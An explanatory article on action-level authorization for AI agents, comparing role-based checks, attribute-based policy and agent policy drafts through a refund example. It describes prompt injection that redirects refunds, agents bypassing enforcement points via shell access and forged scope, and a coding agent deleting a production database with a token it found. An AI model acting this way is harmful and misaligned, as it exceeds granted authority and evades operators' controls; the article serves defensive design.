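# Action-level policy for AI agents: how systems decide whether a proposed action may run, and on what conditions

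## What is being decided when an AI agent proposes an action?

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out tasks by calling tools and chooses the calls itself. A tool is a function that ordinary software runs at the model's request, such as one that looks up an order, sends an email or refunds a card payment. Many tools only fetch information, but others have side effects, meaning that they make lasting changes outside the conversation. Action-level policy is a set of rules for deciding whether each operation an agent proposes may run, based on its actual values, just before it would run.

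Software usually gets permission to act through credentials and roles, which predate AI agents. A credential is a key, password or token that a service accepts as proof that whoever presents it may use the service. A role is a named bundle of rights, such as "support staff", that an administrator gives to a person or a program. A role that includes refunds lets its holder issue them, but usually doesn't specify which ones, how large or to whom. This is less of a problem in a conventional program, because a programmer fixed the sequence of calls in advance and a colleague could read it. An agent works out the sequence as it goes. Users typically give it only a goal, as Zhou and Zhang (2026) point out in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*. Different paths to the same goal may use different resources and have different effects, so permission for one path need not cover another.

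### One refund, from message to payment

Suppose an online shop has a support agent that reads customers' messages and can issue refunds. The shop lets the agent refund up to $200 by itself. A person has to approve anything larger, and no single refund may exceed $500. The agent's refunds may not total more than $1,000 a day. One customer paid $180 for order A and another paid $350 for order B. Both want their money back, and the agent proposes to refund each order in full.

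Under these rules, the agent can settle order A on its own, but order B needs a person. Both proposals come from the same agent, with the same role, and go to the same tool, so a check on only the role and the tool's name cannot distinguish them.

Suppose the customer behind order A writes that the lamp arrived broken. The shop's application passes the message to the model, along with a description of each available tool. The description lists the tool's parameters, which are the named values that a call has to fill in. The model calls a lookup tool first and reads the order. Then it writes another tool call, a structured request to run a named function with specific parameter values:

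```json
{
  "id": "call_002",
  "name": "issue_refund",
  "input": {
    "order": "A",
    "amount": 180,
    "destination": "original card"
  }
}
```

Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* gives much the same format for the Claude models' tool calls, with an identifier, the name of the tool and an input. Once every value is filled in, the request describes one action. For order B, the agent would write the same record but with that order and an amount of 350.

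When an AI agent proposes an action, such as a payment, the action has not happened yet. "The model never runs anything on its own," according to Anthropic's *How tool use works*. The model requests a function call, other code runs the function and returns the result, and the model continues from there, perhaps with another call. The policy check happens after the request and before the function runs.

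Two components check the call. The enforcement point sits between the agent and the tool, where it intercepts the call, holds it, and then carries out the decision. The decision point evaluates the policy and returns that decision. Both terms come from older work on access control. *Authorization API 1.0* (Gazitt, Brossard and Tulshibagwale, 2026) standardizes the messages between the two components, so a company can combine components from different suppliers. Each request specifies a subject, an action and a resource, and may add a context. For order A, the subject is the support agent, the action is a refund with its amount and destination, and the resource is the order. The context might include the time and the total the agent has already refunded that day. The enforcement point must block the request if the decision is false; if it is true, the enforcement point passes the call to the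 refund tool, which pays the refund.

Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells a system of this kind, and its tutorial, *Getting started with Policy in AgentCore*, uses refunds as the example. A gateway intercepts the call, a policy engine evaluates it, and a small hosted program processes the refund. The single rule permits amounts under $1,000, so a test call for $500 passes and one for $2,000 fails. Because the tool's only parameter is the amount, the rule would also permit a $900 refund on a $20 order.

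The decision can therefore only be as good as the facts that reach the decision point, and it matters who supplied them. A discount policy in AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* uses the customer's tier, which comes from a login token the model cannot alter, and the order quantity, which the model wrote in the tool call. In the refund case, the $180 in the record is also only the agent's proposal. The decision point needs the shop's own order system to supply the amount the customer actually paid.

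*Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) formalizes the procedure. Let *s* be the current state, meaning the facts the policy depends on, and let *t* be the proposed call. The monitor, the component that checks each call, suspends *t* and computes the state that would follow, *s′* = Δ(*s*, *t*). A predicate Π then maps *s′* to Allow or Block. On Block, the monitor discards *s′*, leaves the state at *s* and sends the agent an explanation of what went wrong. On Allow, the tool runs and *s′* becomes the current state. Suppose the agent has already refunded $900 today. Refunding Order A would bring the total to $1,080, and the monitor would block it, although it would have allowed the same call that morning. The monitor is therefore deciding whether a particular action may run in a particular state.

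### Why the check sits outside the model

Writing the shop's limits into the agent's instructions isn't reliable enough for a spending limit, because it would probably work only most of the time. A language model's output varies, and AWS notes that nobody can predict or guarantee its decisions in advance. The model can also produce a harmful call with complete confidence. A fixed rule, by contrast, returns the same result for the same inputs.

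A more serious difficulty comes from the text the agent reads. In an *indirect prompt injection* attack, someone who cannot address the model directly plants an instruction in data that the agent will read later. This works because the model receives the operator's instructions, the user's request and the retrieved material as text, and has "no structural mechanism to separate these categories" (*Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation*, 2026). For example, the delivery note on order B might contain a sentence claiming that support has verified a new card and that the refund should go to it. The agent reads the note while looking up the order, then writes a well-formed tool call that has the right order and amount but sends the money to a stranger's card.

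How often such attacks succeed varies considerably between models. In *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark covering several model families, an AI judge found that an average of 19.6% of attack runs compromised the agent, while a rule-based check found 15.4%. GPT-5 often treated the planted instructions as legitimate prerequisites of the job. It still completed the user's task in 94.3% of attacked runs, so a supervisor who checked only whether the customer got an answer would not notice the attack. Some newer models resist much better. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reports a success rate of 2.0% after 15 attempts against Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8, and no successes in 129 browser scenarios. OpenAI, however, has conceded that the problem may never be fully solved.

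Some of the alarming figures are also artefacts of scoring. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* re-scored one set of runs in two ways. The attack success rate was 21.7% when any use of the attacker's target tool counted as a success, but 1.2% when the scorer also considered the call's arguments. This is a reason to distrust high injection rates. It also shows why policy has to check argument values, since most of the calls that looked like successful attacks based on the tool alone were not.

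An attacker can also openly argue with the agent. *Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) reports on a public contest in which people tried to talk an AI banking agent into unauthorized transfers. Under a permissive policy, 588 of 788 attempts (74.6%) succeeded. The model itself stopped about a quarter of the attempts, never proposing a transfer in 202 of them. Under the most restrictive policy, none of 879 attempts succeeded. However, participants chose which level to attack, and Uchibeke founded the company that makes the product. More importantly, the restrictive policy granted no capabilities and set a limit of $0. The result is decent evidence that persuading the model is not enough to get a call past an external check. It cannot show how well a policy with realistic limits would separate good transfers from bad ones, because this policy allowed no transfers.

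A middle option is to put the check inside the refund tool itself. AWS acknowledges that this is more robust than instructing the model, but says such checks become hard to audit when they are scattered across many tools. That matters little for a shop with one refund tool, where a few lines of code in the tool might work just as well as a separate decision point. The case for a separate decision point gets stronger as the number of tools grows and the rules change.

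The check must be out of the agent's reach, wherever it sits. *Agenra* (2026), a policy language for agents, assumes that planted text can influence which operations the agent picks, with what arguments and in what order. The agent may propose calls but may not change the policy or issue approvals, and the monitor must block a violating call even if the agent proposes it deliberately. The shop therefore doesn't have to work out whether a bad refund came from an attack, a persuasive customer or a slip. The monitor still can't enforce a rule that is missing from the policy, and if someone compromises the directory from which it takes a payee's address, it will apply its rule correctly and still allow a payment to the wrong address.

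### Every path has to pass the check

The requirement behind all this goes back at least to Anderson's (1972) *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, a report for the US Air Force. The report describes a *reference monitor*, which validates every reference a program makes to data, devices or other programs. Anderson required that nobody can tamper with the mechanism that implements it, that the system always invokes it, and that it is small enough for people to analyse and test completely. If the system suspends the check for some group of programs, those programs become part of the security apparatus and have to meet the same standard.

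Anderson's example of a failure was the HIS 635 computer with its operating system, GCOS III. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but the program had to call the operating system for input and output, and most of the operating system ran with the memory check suspended. GCOS III was also too large to serve as a reliable checking mechanism itself. It had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many for anyone to test completely, and several teams had already broken in. In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* made the requirement a general design principle called *complete mediation*, under which the system must check every access to every object for authority.

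Agents make this hard to achieve. Suppose the shop's agent also has a tool for running commands on a server, so that it can read error logs, and the payment provider's key is in a file on that server. The agent can read the key and use it to send the provider a $5,000 refund request directly. This request bypasses the enforcement point in front of the refund tool, so none of the limits in the shop's policy are applied to it.

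Other gaps are less obvious. AWS's enforcement covers only the tool traffic that developers route through its gateway. Uchibeke's check runs as a hook in the agent framework, the software that runs the loop of calls and results, and Uchibeke says it protects nothing unless the framework calls it. Some tools run on the model provider's side. With Anthropic's web search and hosted code execution, for instance, the operation has usually finished by the time the application learns of it, so an enforcement point in the application acts too late. Zhou and Zhang observe that one call can also set off a chain of effects in other tools, other agents and outside services. A check on the first call does not cover those effects.

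Some designers therefore move the check to a lower level. *Kairos* (2026) criticizes monitors placed where tools start because they see only the actions an agent declares. It places its own monitor where data enters and leaves an isolated machine, with no other channel open. *AgentBouncer* (2026) intercepts system calls, the requests that a running program makes to the operating system, so it can block a harmful step hidden inside an apparently harmless tool. At these lower levels, however, a refund appears as bytes on their way to a payment provider, and the order, the amount and the daily total may be hard to recover. Uchibeke gives the example of an agent with a $100 limit that makes a $500 charge. A sandbox, which confines what a program can reach, allows the charge because the network connection is permitted. The shop would want a check at the refund tool to enforce its limits, and confinement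 underneath to block ways around that check.

### When no rule applies

A policy never lists everything an agent might try. Under *default deny*, the system refuses any action that no policy permits. Saltzer and Schroeder call this principle "fail-safe defaults" and credit it to a suggestion by E. Glaser in 1965. They justify it by comparing the effects of a designer's mistakes. If the designer forgets a permission, the system refuses a legitimate action, and a user soon complains. If the system instead allows anything not prohibited and the designer forgets a prohibition, it allows an action it should refuse, and perhaps nobody notices in normal use.

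In the shop, order A's refund goes ahead because a rule permits refunds of up to $200. The absence of a prohibition would not have been enough. Suppose a developer gives the agent a new tool for issuing store credit and forgets to write a rule for it. Under default deny, the first customer who should get credit gets none, and the developer hears about it within a day or so. Under the opposite default, the agent could hand out unlimited credit, since the shop's limits cover only refunds. AWS's gateway denies by default once it has a policy attached. In Uchibeke's contest, 1,453 of the 2,419 refusals concerned capabilities that nobody had granted the agent.

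Default deny also applies to outages. In Uchibeke's specification, a call fails if the authorization service is unavailable, so an outage would stop all of the shop's refunds, including order A's. An operator can choose to let such calls through during development, and the log records that choice. Default deny does not correct a permission that is too broad. The AWS tutorial's gateway refuses everything its rule doesn't allow, but it would still pay $900 on the $20 order.

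## Why is a role not enough when an agent composes the actions?

Role-based access control (RBAC) means granting rights through roles. *Role-Based Access Controls* (Ferraiolo and Kuhn, 1992) described the idea formally, with hospitals and banks among its examples. A pharmacist's role includes dispensing drugs but not prescribing them. Roles save work because staff come and go more often than jobs change. An administrator can add a new pharmacist to an existing role instead of granting each right separately.

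Ferraiolo and Kuhn gave three rules: a user needs an active role to do anything, the user must be authorized to take on that role, and the user can execute a transaction only if the role includes it. They noted that "only if" allows further restrictions, since a transaction's presence in the role does not guarantee that it may run. Action-level policy adds such restrictions. The role still determines whether the support agent may issue refunds at all, and the policy decides on each refund.

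### What a role check looks at

Ferraiolo, Sandhu and colleagues (2001), in *Proposed NIST Standard for Role-Based Access Control*, give a fuller definition. It starts from a set of operations and a set of objects, which are the resources to protect. A permission is a set of pairs, each with one operation and one object. One relation assigns users to roles, and another assigns permissions to roles. A user opens a session *s* and activates some roles in it. The check then comes down to this:

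allowed(*s*, operation, object) is true if and only if some role active in *s* has a permission that contains the pair (operation, object).

What the user gets this way is an entitlement, a standing right to use a kind of operation on a kind of resource. An action-level policy computes a function with more inputs:

decide(subject, operation, resource, parameter values, context, state) → outcome

Suppose the shop's support agent holds a role called "refund agent", whose permission contains the pair (issue refund, customer orders). The role check doesn't receive the refund amount or the day's total, so it gives the same result for a $180 refund and an $18,000 refund.

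| Proposed refund | Already refunded that day | Role check | The shop's policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| $180 on order A | $0 | Permit | Permit |
| $180 on order A | $900 | Permit | Refuse |
| $350 on order B | $0 | Permit | Ask for approval |
| $18,000 on order A | $0 | Permit | Refuse |

The shop could try to fix this with finer permissions, which RBAC allows. *Role-Based Access Control Models* (Sandhu, Coyne and colleagues, 1996) says a permission can cover an entire subnetwork or a single field of a single record. So the shop might define "refund up to $200" and "refund from $200 to $500" as two operations and give the agent only the first. But software still has to look at the amount to know which operation a call belongs to, so the split moves the value check without removing it. A rule that no refund may exceed what the customer paid would need a separate permission for every order. *Guide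 to ABAC Definition and Considerations*, from the US standards institute NIST, describes a similar problem as "role explosion", where administrators create many ad hoc roles with few members to approximate conditions that a role can't express. The daily total can't be split up this way, because whether a refund exceeds it depends on earlier refunds.

A small formal change lets a permission depend on parameter values. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026), which proposes a permission system for coding agents, writes a permission as a pair (*e*, φ), where *e* is a type of effect and φ is a test on the call's arguments. The permission covers a call if the tool has that effect and the arguments pass the test. With "refund" as the effect and "amount ≤ 200" as the test, the permission covers order A's refund but not order B's. However, the formula has no term for state, so it would still permit order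 A's refund after the shop had reached its daily limit.

### What used to cover the gap

Banks could use roles even though roles ignore amounts, partly because Ferraiolo and Kuhn defined a "transaction" as a program together with the data it touches, which developers bound together at design time. In their example, a bank teller records deposits and an accounting supervisor corrects errors. Both need the same read and write access to the same files, but they run different processes, which write different values. Ferraiolo and Kuhn considered it impractical to check afterwards whether each change was legitimate, so they relied on someone certifying the program beforehand.

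Before the shop had an agent, a support worker might have opened an order's page and pressed a refund button. The page's code took the amount from the order and the card from the payment record. The worker could pick the wrong order, but couldn't send $18,000 to a stranger's card, because no series of clicks produced that call. The worker might also have noticed that a customer's story made no sense. A coarse role was enough because the code limited which combinations of values anyone could submit, and a person chose which of those to submit.

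*The Stochastic Deputy* (Baig, Gillani and colleagues, 2026) explains that such designs assume the program's code determines the values in a given caller's request. Under that assumption, an attacker who wants different values must change the code or steal the credential. The assumption fails for an agent, because planted text can change the values without a code change or a stolen credential.

### What changes when a model writes the call

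Many agent frameworks are still built as if a role were enough. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) distinguishes capability gating, which determines which tools an agent has, from authorization, which decides whether each call may run with its actual values. It audits the public code of LangChain/LangGraph and LlamaIndex, two frameworks for building agents, and of Stripe's toolkit for connecting agents to its payment service. All three limit which tools the agent can use, but by default none of them checks the values in a call against a policy and refuses the call if the check fails. Stripe's toolkit lets a developer choose the permitted kinds of action and restrict the API key, but within those limits it forwards the amount, currency and customer that the model supplied.

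In an audit, Mellafe Zuvic demonstrated the gap with a fixed tool call that changed a merchant's payout account to an attacker's. LangChain's normal code ran the call against a simulated payment system. A type check would not have stopped it, because the attacker's account number was a valid string. The audit covers framework defaults, so it doesn't show that finished products lack checks on each call. Developers can add approval steps, and Stripe's servers may apply checks that aren't in the public code. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites the audit as evidence that framework defaults lag behind research designs, several of which check each call.

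The most direct consequence is that an agent can reach every combination of values its entitlement covers. Baig and colleagues write this as a formula for a service in which many customers, or tenants, share one database. If E(*p*) is the set of tenants that caller *p* may access, then

Reachable(*p*) = the union of the records of every tenant *t* in E(*p*).

A single planted instruction exposes everything the caller is entitled to access, not only the tenant the user was working on. An experiment tested this with eight model configurations. In one arm, the tool took a tenant identifier and the service correctly checked that the credential covered it. Given a plausible pretext to read data outside the task's scope, the agents tried to do so in 26 of 41 trials, and the service returned the data all 26 times. The check worked as designed, but it tested only whether the credential covered the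 tenant, when it also needed to test whether this request should read that tenant's data.

Untrusted text makes this worse than an ordinary software bug. Security researchers have long known about the *confused deputy*, a privileged program that an attacker tricks into using its authority on the attacker's behalf. Baig and colleagues call an agent a "stochastic" deputy because its output varies and it can't reliably tell instructions from data. They add that testing can't certify one, because passing any number of trials only bounds the failure rate.

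That rate can be high. Mellafe Zuvic reports tests on 27 models with planted instructions that presented a forbidden action as a necessary part of the user's task. The 12 cheaper models attempted the action in 60.3% of trials on average, and the 15 flagship models in 18.9%. These were attempts in a sandbox, not successful thefts, and the rates varied widely within each group. Still, a shop that picks a cheap model to handle a high volume of support messages should not count on it to refuse.

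Speed matters too. A person clicking through order pages might issue about one refund a minute. An agent issuing a $180 refund every second would pay out $10,800 in the first minute, with each refund under the shop's $200 limit. The role would permit all of them, and so would a policy that checked each amount separately.

Some tools are so general that the name of the operation says almost nothing about what it will do. A shell runs whatever command it receives, so permission to use one can cover both reading a log and erasing a disk. People grant such permissions readily. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that, by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users of its coding agent had written a standing rule to allow shell commands. It also reports that 5% allow any command and another 43% allow whole interpreters such as Python, which Anthropic considers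 essentially equivalent.

To write a useful condition for a shell, the policy author has to parse the command. The system in *Authority Is Not a String* splits compound commands into their parts, strips input and output redirections, and rejects commands that insert the output of another command. It then compares each part with a list of allowed prefixes. This takes much more work than checking whether an amount is below $200, and a Python program would need a different analysis.

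A developer can avoid some of this by giving the agent a narrower tool. Baig and colleagues recommend removing the tenant parameter and taking the tenant from a verified credential, so the model can't express the forbidden request through the tool. Similarly, a shop tool that accepted only an order number and looked up the amount and the card itself would restore the safety of the old refund button. The shop should probably try this first, but it rules out partial refunds, and someone still has to enforce the approval threshold and count the day's total. The model must also have no other route. In 12 of 56 trials, Baig and colleagues' agents got around the missing parameter by forging the scope, which the system had stored where they could write to it.

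### Banks and attribute-based systems got there first

Software was basing access decisions on values, such as the size of a deposit, long before AI agents existed. *A Financial Institution's Legacy Mainframe Access Control System* (Marshall, 2002) describes a system that Canada Trust, a Canadian financial company, began using around 1978. Before each sensitive function, the banking software called a shared routine to check whether the user held a particular keyword. In Marshall's simplified example, a deposit under $10,000 requires the keyword DEP, and a larger one requires HIDEP, which only staff who meet extra requirements receive. Reversing a mistaken transaction takes two people. The supervisor logs in at the first employee's terminal, and the software then checks the supervisor's own keyword.

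This already covers most of the shop's policy, including a threshold on the amount and a second person for the riskier cases. The system ran for 22 years, and its users included cash machines. Marshall tried to express it in the proposed standard for role-based access control (RBAC), which had no apparent way to require two people for one transaction.

Attribute-based access control (ABAC) generalizes role-based access control (RBAC), which is roughly the special case in which the attribute is the role. NIST defines ABAC as granting or denying operations according to attributes of the subject and object, environment conditions such as the time, and policies written in those terms. For example, an ABAC rule could let support staff refund only orders from the past 30 days.

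It is less clear whether NIST's definition covers the refund amount. The guide states that operations have no attributes and come from a fixed set of values, such as read or delete. A strict reading leaves no natural place for "$350". This matters little because the same guide accepts XACML, an older policy language that does have attributes for actions, as consistent with ABAC. Newer languages such as Cedar can also compare an amount with a limit in one line. The objection is right about checking the values in a single call, where work on agents adds little beyond applying the idea where framework defaults omit it.

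The case for a new kind of control is stronger when a decision depends on earlier calls. In 1996, Sandhu and colleagues treated controlling sequences of operations as outside the scope of RBAC and suggested building other controls on top of it. Madhira (2026), in *Digital Identity for Agentic Systems*, gives the example of an agent that may place orders of up to $2,000 each but no more than $50,000 in a week. Madhira argues that common authorization systems decide on access at one point in time and have no standard way to express a weekly limit like this.

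*The Agent Action Decision Protocol (AADP)* (Saha, 2026) drafts a standard for this kind of decision. It borrows from XACML the separation of decision point and enforcement point, as well as obligations, which are duties attached to a permission. It adds budgets that several tools share, approvals that can expire, and a switch that stops everything. If the shop's agent can issue both card refunds and store credit, a shared budget would stop it from paying $1,000 through each.

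Saha claims that no policy can express this state by evaluating one call at a time. That is a little too strong, because an ABAC engine could receive the day's total as an attribute and compare it with $1,000. But reading attributes doesn't update the total, so another component has to record each refund before the next decision. Banks have long used running totals to cap daily cash withdrawals. The new part is moving such records out of individual applications and into a decision point that all of the agent's tools share.

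The other addition is that the policy's author may not have anticipated the action itself, especially when an agent writes shell commands or combines several tools. At Canada Trust, a developer and the product's owner planned each new function, chose a keyword for it and wrote the check into the code, so someone had considered every action before a user could perform it. NIST counts the ability to cover users the author never anticipated among the main benefits of ABAC, but the operations those users perform still come from a fixed set.

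Zhou and Zhang conclude that authorization must stay tied to the operations an agent actually performs and the conditions under which those operations take effect. For example, if a policy lets an agent disclose information only to an approved recipient, the same restriction must apply to any other agent that takes over part of the work and to the tools that send the information. A list of approved tool names wouldn't enforce that restriction.

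### Two cases

In the first case, the dangerous parameter value was itself a role. Anthropic reports that someone at the company asked its coding agent to set up read-only access to billing information. The agent instead selected a cloud role with full administrative control of the account. A model judge, an AI model that decides whether a proposed action is acceptable, blocked the call because the role didn't match the request.

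To complete the task, the agent would have needed the right to assign roles. If its credential included that right, a check on the operation alone would have permitted both assignments, because assigning a billing role and assigning an administrator role are the same operation with different values. A fixed rule against assigning administrator roles would have caught this mistake, but not a role that was only somewhat too broad, since recognizing that requires knowing what the person asked for. Anthropic's account is brief, and the company was promoting the feature that blocked the call, so the account is better evidence that such mistakes happen than of how often they do.

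The second case involved a real deletion at PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental businesses. Its founder, Crane, gives an account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. On April 24, 2026, a coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. It ran into a credential problem and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. It searched for a token and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created that token for adding and removing web domains, but it also worked for deleting volumes. In nine seconds, one request deleted the production database and the backups in the same volume.

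The agent later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. Crane treats this as a confession, but a model's later explanation is weak evidence of what led to the action. Writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab confirms that the request carried a valid token with access to the whole account, and that the service treated it like any request from a deployment script. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) lists a 30-hour outage and significant data loss. But Railway later recovered the database, and Abdelwahab says the customer has all of its data back.

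A check on the token's rights would have permitted this deletion, and in effect that is what happened. A token that could only manage domains would have prevented it. Crane complains that Railway offered no way to limit tokens like this. Abdelwahab replies that tokens for a single project or workspace did exist, but concedes that the process for creating a token did not make the right choice obvious. So the incident is partly an argument for assigning rights more carefully, which RBAC's inventors also wanted.

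Assigning roles carefully is not enough when an agent's job includes deleting old volumes. Its role must permit deletion, but whether a particular deletion is safe depends on facts about the volume, such as whether a live service is using it and whether a separate backup exists. An action-level rule could check those facts before the deletion and send doubtful cases to a person. Railway instead gave users time to undo deletions made through its API. Its dashboard already kept deleted volumes for 48 hours, but the API erased them at once. According to Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026), the API now keeps them for 48 hours too, so an agent with an overly powerful token can still delete a production volume, but the owner has two days to restore it.

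## What can a policy answer besides yes and no?

Order B already needs a third answer, namely that a person must decide. Other situations call for further answers:

| Outcome | Does the action run? | What the enforcement point must do | Refund case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permit | Yes | Pass the call to the tool unchanged | Order A, $180, early in the day |
| Refuse | No | Block the call and return a reason | A $600 refund, above the maximum |
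| Rehearse without effect | No | Block the real call; simulate and log it if useful | In a trial week, order A's refund appears in the log but no money moves |
| Ask for approval | Not yet | Hold the call and alert a person | Order B, $350 |
| Demand fresh state | Not yet | Read the named fact again and request a new decision | Order A's payment record is an hour old, and a colleague may have refunded it since |
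| Permit within limits | Yes, on a condition | Compare the final values with the limit before sending | The shop deducts return postage later, so order A gets at most $180 |
| Permit with a narrower credential | Yes, on a condition | Use a key that works only for this action | The key covers one refund of $180 on order A |
| Permit with obligations | Yes, on a condition | Fulfil the attached duties or don't run the call | The enforcement point must also record the payment |

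The list combines answers from several designs, and none of the designs compared below includes all eight. Refusing and rehearsing stop the action. Asking for approval and requiring fresh state postpone it, so the same refund may still run later. The last three rows are conditions on a permission, and one permission can have all three.

In the Agent Action Decision Protocol, Saha proposes that reviewers reject a new verdict if an existing verdict plus a reason already produces the same behaviour. By that test, "over the daily limit" is only a reason for refusing. "Ask for approval" is a separate verdict because the enforcement point has to hold the call and alert someone.

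### Why an agent that tries again needs to know the difference

An agent that hits an error may look for another way to finish the task, as the agent that deleted PocketOS's database did. If the shop's enforcement point returned only "failed" for order B, the agent might repeat the call, offer store credit, or split the refund into $200 and $150, each small enough to pass without approval.

If the answer is "waiting for approval" with a reference number, the agent can tell the customer and move on to the next message. If it is "refused, above the $500 maximum", repeating the call is pointless, but a smaller refund might go through. Uchibeke's specification, the Open Agent Passport, gives each refusal a code for this purpose, and its sample refund policy has separate codes for an excessive amount, an unsupported currency and an unlisted reason for the refund. Saha also has the decision point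 send refusals with the web's ordinary success status, because a refusal is a successful evaluation, and reserves error statuses for breakdowns. If refusals were sent as errors, software that automatically repeats failed requests would keep resubmitting a refund that the policy had rejected.

Detailed reasons can help attackers too. OASIS, the industry body behind the policy language XACML, warns that someone who can send unlimited requests can exploit even a bare "Permit" or "Deny". If the shop's approval threshold is between $1 and $1,000, ten well-chosen requests would find it to the dollar. This hardly matters for a spending limit, which still holds when the attacker knows it, but it matters more for a fraud rule, because an attacker who learns which detail triggered the rule can change that detail.

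Some designs also react to the number of refusals. *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (2026) lists repeated policy denials among the signals that can move an agent from a normal state to a restricted or quarantined one. A shop that did this would have to leave requests for approval out of the count. Otherwise, a well-behaved agent could end up in quarantine after handling many $350 refunds that need approval.

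### Seven vocabularies

Published systems divide this range of answers differently. Those compared here are XACML 3.0, which dates from 2013; Cedar, the policy language that AWS uses for its agent gateway; and three research designs. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (Errico, 2026) specifies five answers, *Faramesh* (2026) has three, and *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (Raghav, Pandi and colleagues, 2026) pairs three decisions with a set of obligations.

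| System | Answers | What accompanies them |
|---|---|---|
| XACML 3.0 (OASIS) | Permit, Deny, NotApplicable, Indeterminate | Obligations and advice |
| Cedar | Allow, Deny | The policies that settled the result, and any errors |
| Open Agent Passport (Uchibeke) | Allow, Deny, Escalate | A reason code and a signed record |
| Agent Action Decision Protocol (Saha) | Permit, deny, propose, dry run, observe, replay | A reason code, two tiers, obligations |
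| AARM (Errico) | Allow, Deny, Modify, Step-up, Defer | The matching policy and its reason |
| *Faramesh* | Permit, Defer, Deny | A new evaluation after any deferral |
| UPA (Raghav and colleagues) | Allow, Deny, Approve | Obligations |

The same word can mean different things in different systems. Errico uses Step-up when a person must confirm the action and Defer when information is missing or contradictory, while *Faramesh* uses Defer in both cases. In the design by Raghav and colleagues, Approve means that the action still needs approval, but a developer could easily misread it as approval already given.

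Besides Permit and Deny, XACML has two decisions that describe the evaluation. NotApplicable means no policy matched the request, and Indeterminate means the decision point couldn't reach a result. OASIS notes that many web servers treat NotApplicable as Permit, which is dangerous because a small difference in spelling can keep a rule from matching a request. For example, a rule against refunds above 500 "USD" might not match a call that contains "usd". The standard therefore calls for the enforcement point to deny access unless it receives an explicit Permit.

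An XACML decision can also carry obligations, which the enforcement point must fulfill, and advice, which it may ignore. LDAPWiki gives the example of a doctor who may open a patient's file, provided that the enforcement point records this in the hospital's access log. In a draft of version 4.0, OASIS merges obligations and advice into a single "notice" with a flag for whether it is binding.

Cedar has no answer for "ask a person", but an application can build one. The shop might write these rules:

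```
permit (principal, action == Action::"issue_refund", resource)
when { context.amount <= 200 };

permit (principal, action == Action::"issue_refund", resource)
when { context.amount <= 500 && context.approved };

forbid (principal, action == Action::"issue_refund", resource)
when { context.amount > 500 };
```

For order B, the application first queries the policy with "approved" set to false and gets Deny. It then repeats the query with "approved" set to true and gets Allow, which shows that the refund needs a supervisor's approval. A $600 refund gets Deny both times. This works, but the postponement exists only in the application's code, so every application that uses the policy has to implement the two queries correctly. For the real decision, the value of "approved" must come from the approval system, not from the model's call.

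### The Agent Action Decision Protocol in detail

Saha's draft covers more of this topic than the other specifications, but it has much less standing than XACML. It is an individual submission to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, and such drafts have no formal standing there. It expires on March 5, 2027, and should be cited only as work in progress, according to its cover note.

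The draft defines six verdicts and twelve reason codes. It lists them separately, but most of the pairings follow from the definitions:

| Verdict | What the enforcement point does | Reason codes | Refund case |
|---|---|---|---|
| permit | Runs the action and reports the result once | passed | Order A |
| deny | Does not act | kill_switch, default_deny, bounds, budget_exhausted, rate_exhausted, malformed | A $600 refund: bounds |
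| propose | Does not act, and passes on an approval number | tier_confirm, effect_floor, no_compensating_command | Order B: tier_confirm |
| dry_run | Does not act, but may simulate | dry_run | The trial week |
| observe | Reads freely, with no report | observe | Looking up order A |
| replay | Honours the earlier answer and does not act again | The original reason | A duplicate request for order A |

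Among the deny codes, "bounds" means that a parameter broke its limit. The two "exhausted" codes mean that a limit has been reached, one on a total amount and the other on the number of events in a period. "Malformed" means that the decision point couldn't read the request. An enforcement point that receives a verdict it doesn't recognize must not act. A very simple enforcement point may support only permit and deny, so it would refuse order B outright, which is safe but not much use to the customer.

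Each type of action also has a tier from 0 to 3, and a higher tier means less autonomy. Tier 0 is for reading. Tier 1 actions may run automatically but must be reversible, and tier 2 actions may run automatically within a budget. Tier 3 actions always need a person. The answer includes both the tier that the policy assigned and the tier that finally applied. In the draft's worked example, a transfer of 4,000 euros starts at tier 2, but a stricter rule for that class of effects raises it to tier 3, with the reason code "effect_floor".

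The draft is ambiguous about whether a person must approve every refund. A refund is hard to reverse because the shop would need the customer's cooperation to get the money back, and Saha advises against calling an action reversible in that case. That rules out tier 1. Tier 2 looks right for order A, since its definition doesn't mention reversibility. But the draft's summary says that an irreversible action never runs autonomously, which would mean a person has to approve every refund. The numbered rule on irreversible actions applies only to tier 1, so the summary is probably meant to apply only to tier 1 as well.

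The draft is also unclear about duplicates. It lists "replay" as a verdict, but elsewhere it tells the decision point to return the original verdict unchanged, optionally marked as a repeat. If the agent's software sends order A's request twice, it may get "permit" twice. Each permit number is good for only one attempt, so the enforcement point has to recognize the old number, or it could pay the customer $360.

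### May a policy rewrite the action?

A policy could change an action before letting it run, for example by cutting a proposed $600 refund to $500. Errico's Modify does this with a function *f* that turns the proposed action *a* into a new action *a′* = *f*(*a*), and the record must show the change and the reason for it. The agent then doesn't have to submit a revised proposal. Few people would object to some rewrites, such as removing a password from an outgoing email.

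Changing an amount is harder to defend. The customer expects $600 and gets $500, and unless the result includes the reduction, the agent will probably announce a full refund. If the agent notices the missing $100, it may send that as a second refund, which is small enough to need no approval. Rewriting also helps attackers more than refusal does. If planted text makes the agent propose $5,000, refusing would block the payment, but reducing it to $500 would give the supervisor an ordinary-looking proposal to approve.

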